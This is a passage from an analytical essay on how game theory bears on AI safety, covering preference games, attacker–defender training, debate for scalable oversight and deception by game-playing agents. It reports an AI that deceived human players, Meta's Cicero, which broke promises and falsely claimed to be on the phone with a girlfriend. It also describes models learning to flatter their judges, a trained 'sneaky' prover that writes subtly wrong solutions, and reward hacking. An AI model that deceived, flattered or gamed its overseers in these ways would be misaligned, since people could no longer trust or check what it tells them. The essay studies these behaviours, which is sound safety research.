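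There is reason to doubt how much the game contributed, because GPT-4o supplied the strong answers, rated the candidates and judged the final test. Tsai and colleagues cite a study in which judges favoured models that had trained on the judge's own output, and when they left GPT-4o's answers out of the training, the win rate was 6 to 10 points lower.

Second, the practical method is a repeated form of direct preference optimization, a common technique that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without computing an equilibrium. Tsai and colleagues say their version lacks the mathematical guarantees of the exact algorithm. They also note that SimPO, a related method that doesn't use a game, brought a similar Llama model to 44.7% on the public AlpacaEval leaderboard. The figures aren't directly comparable because the judge and the opponent were different, but a large gain on this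 test doesn't require a game.

Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, leave the model unchanged and play the game each time someone asks a question. The model writes, say, 64 answers, and a preference model compares all 2,016 pairs. The program computes the game's equilibrium, which assigns a probability to each answer, and draws one answer according to those probabilities. On 100 summarisation prompts, this raised the win rate against reference answers from 62.9% to 73.5%. On two sets of more general requests, it rose from 44.1% to 68.8% and from 23.9% to 48.8%. The method improves answers by using more test-time compute, as o1 does, but it can only choose among answers the model could already write.

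No one from the Stratego program helped write these last three papers, so the idea seems to have spread well beyond DeepMind's game researchers.

How much these methods can add depends on how cyclic people's preferences are. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) separates the part of a group's preferences that a single scale can express from the part that it can't. In the example with A, B and C, the second part is the 23-point error in every prediction. The paper proves that when the second part is small, the first round of a natural algorithm for the Nash method gives almost the same result as RLHF, and the main correction comes in the second round. If people's choices rarely form strong cycles, the Nash method is a more complicated way to get roughly the same model as RLHF.

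### What happens if the judge likes flattery

Suppose the judge prefers a flattering answer to an honest one 70% of the time, and also prefers flattery to every other alternative. A model that always flatters will then beat any model that sometimes does something else, so constant flattery is the only equilibrium. RLHF leads to the same result, because flattery also gets the highest score. The game handles cyclic preferences better than RLHF does, but there is no cycle in this case.

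The penalty for moving away from the starting model can preserve some honesty, but only if it is large. If the starting model is honest half the time, the ratio of flattering to honest answers at the equilibrium with the penalty is e<sup>0.2/τ</sup> to 1. With τ at 0.1, the model flatters 88% of the time. With τ at 0.008, the value in the summarisation experiment, it would give fewer than one honest answer in a billion.

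Hosseini and colleagues prove a more general limit on what any such method can do with a faulty judge. For example, an AI judge might rate answer 1 slightly above answer 2, while people might either agree or slightly prefer answer 2. The judge's ratings are the same in both cases, so no algorithm that relies on them can distinguish the two. The safest policy is to give each answer half the time, but even that falls short in both cases, by an amount that grows with the judge's error.

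A defender of the Nash method could reply that it at least reflects disagreement. Munos and colleagues give an example with three groups of almost equal size whose combined preferences form a cycle. A model that maximises the fitted score always gives one answer if the first group is slightly less than a third of the population, and always gives another if it is slightly more. The equilibrium gives each of the three answers about a third of the time in both cases. RLHF with a penalty would also change more gradually, but the equilibrium represents the groups more evenly.

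However, this diversity comes from the cycle. If a consistent majority prefers one answer, even narrowly, the equilibrium without the penalty always gives that answer. In the flattery example, it never gives an honest answer, although people chose honesty 30% of the time. The method therefore offers little protection to minorities in disputes where one side is simply larger.

A preference game trains a model to satisfy a judge, so its effect on safety depends on who the judge is and what instructions the judge receives. It need not make the model flatter people. If the judge values honesty, the same training would push the model towards honest answers.

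The main results of these studies give little evidence about whether preference games make models safer. In the summarisation experiment, researchers asked PaLM 2 only which summary was better. Tsai and colleagues used the UltraFeedback dataset, which includes ratings for honesty and truthfulness, but only their comparison methods learned from those ratings. Direct Nash Optimization used just the prompts. Their main results are win rates, as are those of Hosseini and colleagues. *A Minimaximalist Approach* reports greater robustness to noisy and cyclic preferences, which is a kind of reliability but not a measure of harm. Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026) extended the Nash method to image generators in *Towards General Preference Alignment*, and they too describe their gains as better alignment with human preferences.

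A win rate has some bearing on safety, since a judge may well reject a summary that makes something up or an answer that encourages violence. But the rate also reflects preferences about style, length and detail, so a model can win more often while becoming less honest.

### Win rates, capability and appeal

Alternatively, win rates may mainly measure how capable a model is. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) investigated whether the same is true of a range of safety tests. The title refers to presenting improvements in capability as progress in safety.

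The researchers used a statistical method called principal component analysis to combine the results of 12 tests of abilities such as mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense into one capability score for each model. The method weights the tests to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. For the 26 chat models in the study, the score accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A correlation of 100% means an identical order and 0% means no relationship. They also compared the safety rankings with the amount of computation used to train each model, where they knew or could estimate it.

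| Test of human preference | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training computation |
|---|---|---|
| **MT-Bench**, in which an AI judge assesses conversations | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| **Chatbot Arena**, in which users vote between two anonymous models | 62.1% | 61.5% |

For comparison, the average correlation between pairs of capability tests was 67.5%, and Ren and colleagues counted anything below 40% as low. By this standard, MT-Bench looks much like another capability test. A developer could improve its score by training a larger model and announce the result as progress in alignment.

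This weakens the case for treating these tests as evidence of safety, and counting every preference-game paper as "alignment" would repeat the mistake. Ren and colleagues want researchers to show improvements beyond those expected from ordinary progress. That is close to asking for a net contribution, since improvements that come with every larger model would have happened anyway. But a property can still matter when the correlation is strong. If larger models misunderstand fewer instructions, for example, they may cause fewer accidents.

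It also doesn't follow that preference games make models more capable. Ren and colleagues compared different models, many of which differed greatly in size, rather than one model before and after preference training. The results of Tsai and colleagues suggest that a less capable model can have higher win rates than a more capable one. Their trained Llama 3.1 8B had higher win rates than the untrained Llama 3.1 70B on all four measures they reported. Yet on the capability scale of Ren and colleagues, the previous Llama 3 models of these sizes scored 1.10 and 4.58. Three rounds of preference training are unlikely to have closed such a gap in knowledge and reasoning. More likely, the small model learned to write the kind of answer that GPT-4o tends to choose.

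Tsai and colleagues mention an extreme case in which other researchers submitted a single response, worded to fool the judge, as the answer to every question in AlpacaEval 2.0. Its win rate was 86.5%. A program that gives the same answer to every question is neither capable nor safe, so a high win rate can mean only that the judge has a weakness.

Preference games are therefore weaker evidence than o1 that game-theory research has mainly advanced capabilities. The published gains show that a judge prefers the trained models' answers, but they don't establish that the models can do much they couldn't do before.

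### Training an attacker against a defender

Game theory has a more direct use in safety when the payoff depends on whether a model's response is harmful. In attacker–defender training, one model writes prompts to get a second model to do something it should refuse, such as explain how to build a weapon. The attacker gets a reward when it succeeds, and the defender gets one when it responds safely. Both improve, so the attacker keeps finding new weaknesses for the defender to learn from.

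The defender tries to minimise the success rate of the attacker's best method, which may not be the method it has seen most often. Suppose the attacker can hide a request inside a story or translate it into a rare language. A defender trained only on stories might block 95% of those attacks but just 60% of the translated ones, so the attacker will use translation and succeed 40% of the time. A defender trained on both might block 85% of the stories and 80% of the translations. It blocks fewer stories, but the attacker's best success rate falls from 40% to 20%.

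Cai and colleagues describe several methods of this type. In GPO (2025), the defender became more robust through repeated updates as the attacker's prompts exposed its weaknesses. Other researchers have used similar games to reduce toxic language, train filters that screen a model's input or output, and resist attacks spread over several turns of a conversation. Some train two separate models, while others have one model alternate between attacking and defending.

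This is better evidence for safety than a rise in general win rates, because the training targets harmful behaviour and researchers can check whether attacks succeed less often. It still depends on a judge who can recognise harm. The designer must also reward the defender for being useful, or the defender could win by refusing every request. Cai and colleagues warn that many methods based on this kind of interaction need a lot of computation and are sensitive to training details. These methods can also rest on assumptions that are hard to satisfy when outsiders can't see inside a model.

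The method is also dual-use, because training a strong defender produces a strong attacker that someone could use against other companies' models. And the training covers only attacks on one model by one opponent, so a model that refuses every dangerous request from an opponent might still collude with a copy of itself.

It isn't clear how much credit the labs' game-theory teams deserve for this work. Developers already employed people to look for harmful prompts by hand, and the principle of preparing for an opponent's best move goes back to John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928. Modern research on self-play may have helped with the training, but attacker–defender methods don't need the specialised algorithms that DeepMind developed for Stratego or Carnegie Mellon for poker.

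Game theory can also protect the feedback that models learn from. People who rate a model's answers can exaggerate their preferences, a kind of strategic deception that the Habermas Machine experiments did not address. Cai and colleagues describe methods that set raters' influence or incentives so that each rater does best by reporting honestly. Other games reward AI models for assessing one another truthfully. Researchers also have models debate each other, hoping that the truth will be easier to defend than a falsehood.

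### From experiments to commercial models

The effect of preference games on the world depends largely on whether leading companies use them, and the experiments described here don't show that they do. None of them trained a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time. Tsai and colleagues trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and Hosseini and colleagues used models with 2 to 8 billion. DeepMind's summarisation models were far smaller than the PaLM 2 model that judged them. Hu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, image generators that are now quite old.

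A company could use such a method without announcing it. DeepMind employed most of the people who developed Nash learning from human feedback, so it had the expertise. But that doesn't show DeepMind used it, and a method that works on Reddit summaries may be too expensive or unstable for a large commercial model.

These games are also hard to separate from ordinary training. Munos and colleagues report that another preference method approximates the Nash equilibrium when the model keeps generating new answers to compare. Direct Nash Optimization, in its practical form, looks much like other methods that repeatedly train a model on comparisons of its own answers. A company might therefore be using something close to a preference game without having taken the idea from game theory. In that case, the theory would help explain what the training does, but the training would probably have happened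 without it.

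## Can games between models help people check their answers?

A preference game is only as good as its judge, and people will increasingly have to judge answers they can't check without help, such as a long computer program or a proof in unfamiliar mathematics. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight. *AI safety via debate*, a 2018 OpenAI paper by Irving, Christiano and Amodei, proposed a game as a solution.

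### How a debate works

Two models argue about a question in front of a human judge, who decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so the game is zero-sum.

Suppose the question is where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge now prefers Bob's answer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has no reply that could change the judge's mind.

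The judge doesn't hear most of the possible arguments about Alaska and Bali, because each reply attacks one weak point in the other side's case and the debate follows a single line of argument. A player who abandons that line loses. If Alice had switched to Hawaii, for example, she would have admitted that Bali was better than Alaska. When both players are strong, the outcome of one line is evidence about how the others would have gone, just as a beginner can watch a single game of Go and guess which professional is better.

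Debate is mainly a way to train models. After training, a developer can use the model's opening answer without running a debate. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, Irving and colleagues hope that in every Nash equilibrium both players will tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

### Counting primes with a weak judge

Irving and colleagues support the idea with a theorem from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory a computer needs to solve them. Counting prime numbers shows how it works. Suppose Alice claims there are 80,000 primes below one million, when there are actually 78,498. She must also say how many are below 500,000. She correctly answers 41,538, which leaves 38,462 for the upper half. Bob says the count for the upper half is wrong, so Alice has to split that half in two. After about 20 splits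 they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to do some addition and check whether that number is prime, instead of checking a million numbers.

The theorem covers every problem in a class called PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For each of these problems, a fast judge can reach the right answer after a debate whose length is limited in the same way, provided both sides play perfectly. A judge who checks one model's answer without hearing an opponent can handle only the problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check. Most researchers believe that NP is much smaller than PSPACE.

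The theorem assumes perfect play, which is a lot to assume. If Alice and Bob argued about the primes with up to 300 digits, about 1,000 splits would settle the argument, but they would need exact counts that no computer can work out. The theorem also assumes that the judge never makes a mistake on the last, simple step. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and worry, among other things, that people may believe whatever they want to hear.

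Their experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program trained to recognise a digit from a few randomly chosen pixels. In the debate, two other programs saw the whole image. One argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. The table gives the judge's accuracy.

| Pixels revealed | Random pixels, no debate | Debate, liar can change its story | Debate, liar must stick to one digit |
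|---|---|---|---|
| **4** | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| **6** | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The gains of 12 and 15 percentage points between the first and middle columns are a fairer measure of this experiment than the difference between the first and last columns, which summaries usually report. The judge chose among all ten digits in the first and middle columns, but between only two in the last. The rules also affected which lies worked. The players couldn't reveal black pixels, so an honest player couldn't show a gap where an 8 would have a line, and many successful lies involved the digit 8.

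The experiment involved no people or language. The players chose each pixel by simulating 10,000 continuations with full access to the judge, which brought them close to perfect play. The experiment therefore tested whether honesty has an advantage in a simple game between near-perfect players, but not whether training could produce such players.

### Lies that nobody can find

The first major improvement reduced the computing power that an honest debater needs. In the original theorem, an honest debater may need an exponential number of steps to defend a true answer, which is impossible for a real model. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed debates in which the honest side needs only a moderate number of steps, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power (*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, 2023). The number of human judgements does not grow with the length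 of the task.

For example, one model could draft a long contract and write out the reasoning behind every clause. A second model would flag one step as wrong, and a lawyer would check only that step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues extended the result to judges who don't always give the same answer to the same question. But the method still requires the first model to write out a complete argument that a person could, with enough patience, check from beginning to end.

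Competition between the models is important to this result. Complexity theorists had already proved that a weak checker can verify a powerful computer's work by questioning only that computer. Those proofs apply to tasks with precise mathematical definitions, and the main theorems are false when correctness depends on human judgement. Making two models compete avoids this problem. However, *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops single-model methods for the same kind of computation, so a second model may not always be necessary.

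Writing out a complete argument takes a lot of work. Splitting the question up, as Alice did with the primes, avoids this work but lets a dishonest player hide a lie where nobody can find it. Beth Barnes described this problem of "obfuscated arguments" in 2020, after it came up in experiments.

Suppose the question is whether a number is prime, and the number is the product of two enormous primes. A quick test tells both players that it isn't prime, but neither can find its factors in a reasonable time. Alice lies and says it is prime. She divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Bob knows that one of the ten claims is false, but not which one. If he challenges one at random, he will probably pick a true claim and lose.

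*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) solves this by changing Bob's job. He now only has to give probabilities, rather than find the false claim. Here he can say that exactly one claim is false and that each has a 10% chance of being it. Alice must then choose a claim and say whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and she earns points according to how far off he was.

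Alice doesn't know where the factor is either. If she chooses a range without it, Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she divides that range into ten again, he gives each part a 1% chance and is off by one point, so her trick now gains her almost nothing. She does much better when she honestly makes claims she knows are true, because if Bob doubts them, he makes large errors that she can point out.

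The method works only for arguments whose conclusions don't change when the probabilities change slightly, a condition called stability. If 40 out of 60 studies find that a drug works, a few mistaken studies don't change what the majority found. Bob can defeat some true but less stable arguments by slightly doubting many of their steps, and the method then rejects a true answer. This is safer than accepting a false one, but it makes the trained model less useful.

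Bob may also need a lot of computation. The proven limit includes a factor of 2<sup>3q</sup>, where *q* is the number of claims into which Alice splits each question. That factor is 64 for two claims but about a billion for ten, so a practical version would have to use few claims at a time. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and three of its authors found and corrected the mistake. The corrected theorem still describes models that have reached an equilibrium, which ordinary neural network training can't guarantee.

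Georgios Piliouras, a game theorist known for research on how players learn in games, co-wrote both of these papers, which list him at Google DeepMind. He also co-wrote *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), which studies how much human judgement debate requires. The 2025 proof uses an idea related to learning in games, building up Bob's probabilities through repeated corrections until Alice can barely distinguish them from the truth. The bylines don't show which ideas were his, or whether he belonged to the Game Theory & Multi-Agent team.

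### Do judges reach better answers?

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate with language models as judges. They took 128 questions from each of nine datasets, on subjects such as mathematics, logic and reading comprehension. Each question had two possible answers, and a copy of Gemini 1.5 Pro argued for each. Four models acted as judges, three of them weaker than the debaters.

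Kenton and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge asks it questions. Judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy on every type of task. But the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, and the researchers acknowledge that this makes consultancy easy to beat. A harder test is whether judges are more accurate after a debate than when they answer the question alone.

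When the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest. Giving the judge the article worked better still. On text questions where everyone had the same information, the results were mixed:

- GPT-3.5 was more accurate after a debate. If debate made no difference, a gap this large would appear by chance about 4% of the time.
- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no statistically significant difference.
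- Gemma 7B was less accurate.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro, judging debates between copies of itself, was also less accurate.

Neither allowing more rounds nor having the debaters submit the most persuasive of four drafts made a significant difference. Kenton and colleagues considered the second result a mildly bad sign, because training would also favour persuasive arguments. They note that two 2022 experiments with human debaters and judges also failed to improve accuracy significantly.

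Debate looked better when a model could choose which answer to defend. A lone consultant convinced the judge about as often when it had chosen the wrong answer as when it had chosen the right one. With an opponent present, the judge was much better at noticing wrong answers, though somewhat worse at accepting right ones. This is relevant to everyday use because, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, a person deciding whether to believe a chatbot is in much the same position as a judge hearing a lone consultant.

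In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps. One model proposed a solution to a problem, a second copy acted as a critic that could agree or disagree, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles. The table shows how many points debate added to the judge's score compared with consultancy, on a 100-point scale that gives equal weight to recognising correct and wrong solutions.

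| Task | Debater | Judge | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Programming** | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 |
| **Programming** | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 |
| **Programming** | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| **Puzzles** | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 |
| **Puzzles** | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 |

The three large gains are statistically significant, although the first fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions. In those three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better at this than the judge, and the judge often just summarised what it had read. In consultancy, gpt-oss-20B had checked the solution itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts, depending on the format. With a critic present, that fell to between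 16% and 31%, which suggests that a critic can make a weak judge less careful.

Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and having a second reader look for mistakes once is ordinary peer review, which requires little or no game theory. Rebuttals might still be useful in training, but Elasky and colleagues didn't test that.

A 2025 study by Engels and colleagues compared four oversight games and found that debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the stronger system. But success fell in all four games as the stronger system improved, which is worrying for a method intended for superhuman AI.

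The best recent test of debate with human judges gives it some support. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 human judgements on unfamiliar subjects in science and technology. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

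Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate but did not improve after consultancy. Guessing between the two statements would give 50%, so debate took people from worse than guessing to slightly better. The researchers also asked some judges about a related point that the debate hadn't covered. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the change was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that people carried over what they had learned. The best result came from combining several people's answers in a weighted vote, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

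Language models were less reliable judges. In tests without planted beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. This is a problem for using debate in training, which needs far more judgements than people have time to make, so developers would probably want models to make most of them.

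### Training models to write answers people can check

These experiments all used models as they were, without training them to debate. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did train models at OpenAI, on a related game in which a large model (the prover) writes solutions to school mathematics problems and a small one (the verifier) assesses them. Each round had two stages:

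1. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples that included the prover's work from earlier rounds.
2. The prover learned to play two roles. In the helpful role it got rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. In the sneaky role it got rewards for incorrect solutions that convinced the verifier.

The researchers hoped that solutions a small model could check would also be easy for people to check. They gave contractors 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. As the models' training went on, the contractors became faster and more accurate at assessing the helpful solutions. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as the untrained model's and were correct much more often.

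A second model, trained only to get the right answer, was even better at mathematics. But its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible, and contractors made more mistakes when assessing them. Kirchner and colleagues call the accuracy given up for readability a "legibility tax". A company that competes on accuracy has a reason not to accept that loss. The researchers suggest that a model could reason in whatever way works best and then write a separate proof for people to read. This might suit reasoning models such as o1, whose similar training could also make their reasoning hard to read.

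The game has other drawbacks. Training needed problems with known answers, so the method doesn't yet help with questions that people can't answer. It worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power, but not when they had equal power or when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth. The game also produced a model that is good at writing subtly wrong solutions. In a pilot study with some design flaws, people became worse at spotting this model's mistakes as training progressed. The researchers suggest using the model to train better critics, but someone could also use it to deceive people.

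Carro and colleagues describe two newer projects that trained models through debate itself. Wells and colleagues (2026) used a weaker model as judge and improved accuracy in mathematics, though the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Kenton and colleagues (2026) compared debate training with ordinary training on an AI judge's ratings. Carro and colleagues call the results the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what its developer wanted. This is more direct evidence of a safety benefit than the win rates of preference games, because the researchers measured an unwanted behaviour.

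### Is this game theory's best contribution to safety?

Debate is arguably game theory's clearest contribution to AI safety in the labs. It is meant to help people supervise systems more capable than themselves, and researchers have proved theorems about when a player does best by telling the truth. Tests of cooperation and contracts between simulated agents also address real problems. Nobody has shown that any of these methods makes a deployed model easier to supervise, although the debate experiments come closest.

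Researchers outside the game-theory teams deserve much of the credit. Safety researchers proposed debate, and their theorem comes from complexity theory, where Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian had studied competing provers in 1997. OpenAI's Superalignment Games team, which worked on aligning superhuman AI, ran the prover–verifier experiment. Irving and colleagues did borrow from research on games. They described AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play program, as a debater with the rules of Go as its judge, and expected advances in self-play to carry over to debate. They also cited a 2017 paper by Marc Lanctot, later a member of the Stratego project, and colleagues. Piliouras joined after the basic idea had been developed. His papers made the theory more realistic, but complexity theorists might have found similar results without him.

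Debate can also make models more capable. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that if a weak system can judge a strong one accurately, its feedback could improve the strong one. Elasky and colleagues observe that models lag in creative writing and experimental design, where a computer can't easily check the results. A trustworthy judge would let companies train models on these tasks. Irving and colleagues wanted models trained by debate to be about as strong as those trained without safety measures, so that developers wouldn't have to choose between safety and performance.

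Whether this counts against debate depends on what companies would do without it. If they would wait for better feedback before training models on such tasks, debate would lead to more capable systems sooner, much as Critch feared robustness research would. If they would train the models anyway, using judges that are easy to fool, debate would replace bad feedback with better feedback. The second seems closer to current practice, since Elasky and colleagues report that developers already train models in these areas on ratings from people and other models. On balance, this favours debate, but only if its judgements are more accurate than the ratings they replace.

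The effect so far may be small. None of these experiments trained a commercial frontier model, so they don't show whether any company uses debate to train one. Some of the research has moved to government bodies. Irving worked on the 2025 paper at the UK AI Security Institute, and the Australian AI Safety Institute collaborated on *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026).

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how a developer might argue that debate training had made a system honest. Elasky and colleagues say this argument requires trustworthy rewards from the debates, and assumptions about whether training converges, whether the models explore enough, and whether obfuscated arguments can win. Their experiments tested only whether debate helps a weak judge give more accurate rewards, using programming problems and puzzles whose answers a computer could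 already check.

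## What game-playing agents revealed about deception

Debate is designed for honest players to win, but poker and Diplomacy often reward players who mislead their opponents. Researchers have therefore used programs that play these games to study when machines deceive and what discourages deception.

### Bluffs, broken promises and lies

Suppose Ann and Bob are playing poker for a $2 pot. Ann is equally likely to have a strong hand, which beats Bob's, or a weak one, which loses to it. She can show her cards at once or bet another $2. If she bets, Bob can fold and give up the pot, or match the bet and see her cards.

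If Ann bets only when her hand is strong, Bob should fold whenever she bets, and she wins $1 on average. At the Nash equilibrium, she also bets with half her weak hands, and Bob matches half her bets. Her strong hands then earn $3 on average. Her weak hands earn nothing on average, because the winnings from successful bluffs equal the losses from failed ones. Her overall average is therefore $1.50.

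Even if Bob knows all this, he can't profit from it. One bet in three is a bluff, and at those odds he breaks even whether he folds or matches. He can't tell which bets are bluffs, but he has no false belief about how often Ann bluffs. Brown told Imbue that his poker team had looked for this kind of strategy. A program that finds the equilibrium will bluff without anyone teaching it to.

Diplomacy is different because players make promises. Each of the seven players runs a European power on the eve of the First World War. They negotiate in private, then all reveal their moves at once. One player's army can support another's attack, so a promise of support is valuable, but the rules don't require players to keep it. A player who promises support and then attacks gains only if the victim believed the promise.

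*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than the truth. This definition puts a routine poker bluff in the same category as the betrayal of an ally, and it doesn't require a machine to have beliefs or desires. The paper's examples include a bluff by Pluribus and the feints of AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that sent troops one way in the video game StarCraft II while planning to attack elsewhere. A 2024 post on the linguistics blog Language Log, *AI deception?*, complained that papers on the subject credit chatbots with intentions without seriously discussing the philosophical problems. That is a little unfair to Park and colleagues, whose preprint has an appendix on the question.

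The evidence is easier to judge if bluffs, broken promises, and lies are kept separate. A bluff is an action that hides what a player holds, in a game where everyone expects such actions. A broken promise is a commitment that a player doesn't carry out, whatever the reason. A lie is a statement that contradicts what the player knows or plans at the time. Some broken promises are lies from the start, while others are honest plans that later change. Developers can record a program's plans to tell which happened, but nobody can do this with a human player.

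### How Cicero chose its words

Meta's Cicero, which played Diplomacy in ordinary English, combined a language model with a planner. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), by its developers Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, explains how they tried to keep the two consistent. The language model had 2.7 billion parameters and learned from nearly 13 million messages that people had sent in online games. On its own, it would have imitated the way people talk in Diplomacy, including their lies. The researchers therefore tied each message to an "intent", a set of planned moves for Cicero and the player it was writing to.

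To train the model, the researchers needed to label the human messages with intents. Some players had lied, so the moves that players went on to make weren't reliable labels. The researchers therefore trained another model to predict moves from conversations, using only cases where a lie detector classified the player as truthful about his moves. In a small test, the resulting labels matched the content of the messages 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

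During a game, Cicero worked through these steps:

1. It predicted each player's moves from the board and the conversation. It assumed that players try to do well but don't stray too far from how people usually play. In the formula, a player maximises *expected result − λ × D(strategy, human-like strategy)*, where D is the same measure of difference that Nash learning from human feedback uses and λ sets the strength of the penalty.
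2. It chose its own best move against those predictions.
3. For the player it was writing to, it picked the move that would help Cicero most, out of those the player was likely to make.
4. It wrote a message that fitted both moves, then checked the message with several filters.

Cicero repeated the planning every time it sent or received a message, and at the end of the turn it played its latest plan.

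One group of Cicero's filters looked for nonsense and caught 83% of it in a test. Another looked for messages that didn't fit Cicero's planned moves and caught 65% of them. A third estimated how a message would change the other players' moves and removed it if the change would hurt Cicero. This filter stopped Cicero from telling a neighbour which territory it was about to invade.

The third filter made Cicero discreet. An agent can be discreet without lying, but discretion also helps it take a neighbour by surprise. Cicero predicted its opponents' moves and used the predictions to decide what to leave unsaid, though it did not model how a message would affect a relationship in later turns. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, a paper on how deception arises between agents, therefore understates the design when it cites Cicero as an example of strategic concealment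 that emerges without an explicit model of the opponent.

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league and sent 5,277 messages. Its average score was 25.8%, against 12.4% for its 82 human opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants. The website told users that the site had taken part in AI research, but Meta didn't tell Cicero's opponents they had been playing against a program until the research was over. None of the opponents' messages during the games suggested that they had noticed.

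### "Largely honest", or an expert liar?

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had controlled Cicero's dialogue so that it was "largely honest and helpful". But Park and colleagues examined the published game records and concluded that Cicero was "an expert liar".

In the study's main example, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany that Germany would invade the North Sea, which England held. Cicero then promised England its support there. After England accepted, Cicero told Germany to go ahead because "England thinks I'm supporting him", according to a summary of the study published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. In another game, Cicero attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When the Russian player asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to attack first.

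Before the criticism appeared, Mike Lewis, one of Cicero's developers at Meta, had said that the agent would never intentionally backstab an ally. The LessWrong forum post *we need to talk about cicero* recounts him saying that its messages matched its plans at the time but that those plans sometimes changed. When the journal *Patterns* published the final version of the critique, *AI deception* (2024), Meta told the news agency AFP that Cicero was purely a research project, trained only to play Diplomacy, and that the company had no plans to use the work in its products.

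Park and colleagues reject the change-of-mind defence for the North Sea game because Cicero had planned the invasion with Germany before it reassured England. The forum post points out that the defence is still technically possible. Cicero made a new plan after every message, so it could have switched from invading England to supporting it and back again, with each message matching its plan at the time. The post calls this an absurd way to think about honesty, and gives the example of someone who agrees to share a flat and then gets a job in another city. He has changed his mind, but we would expect him to tell his flatmate promptly. Nothing in Cicero's design made it warn a partner when its plan changed.

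A third explanation is error. Experts judged that 93% of the language model's messages were consistent with Cicero's plan before filtering, and the relevant filter caught 65% of bad messages. These figures come from different tests, but if both held during play, two or three of every hundred messages would have contradicted Cicero's plan at the time it sent them.

The player controlling England is affected the same way under either explanation, but a developer needs to know which is right because the remedies differ. Better filters would reduce errors, while an agent that keeps revising its plans needs a rule about when it must keep a promise. The published messages aren't enough to determine which explanation is right without a record of Cicero's plan at each moment.

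In another example, Cicero broke down for 10 minutes, and when a player asked where it had been, it answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues cite Emily Dinan, one of Cicero's developers, for this exchange. The intents covered only moves on the board, so the method couldn't make Cicero truthful about anything else, including whether it was human.

The examples show that "never intentionally backstab" was at best misleading. But a few striking messages out of more than 5,000 don't show how often Cicero deceived people, or whether it was deceptive more often than the human players were.

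### Cicero compared with people

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues tried to measure this in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024). They ran 24 games in which two to four people played against copies of Cicero, and told the players that a program was taking part. Before each round of negotiation, players entered their planned moves, so the researchers could see whether someone had talked them into a change. Players also marked which of their own messages were lies and which of the messages they received seemed to be lies.

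Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. A program compared the moves that players promised with those they made, and found these rates:

| From | To | Messages with a broken promise | Successful attempts at persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person** | Person | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| **Person** | Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| **Cicero** | Person | 0.8% | 10.9% |
| **Cicero** | Cicero | 0.6% | 7.0% |

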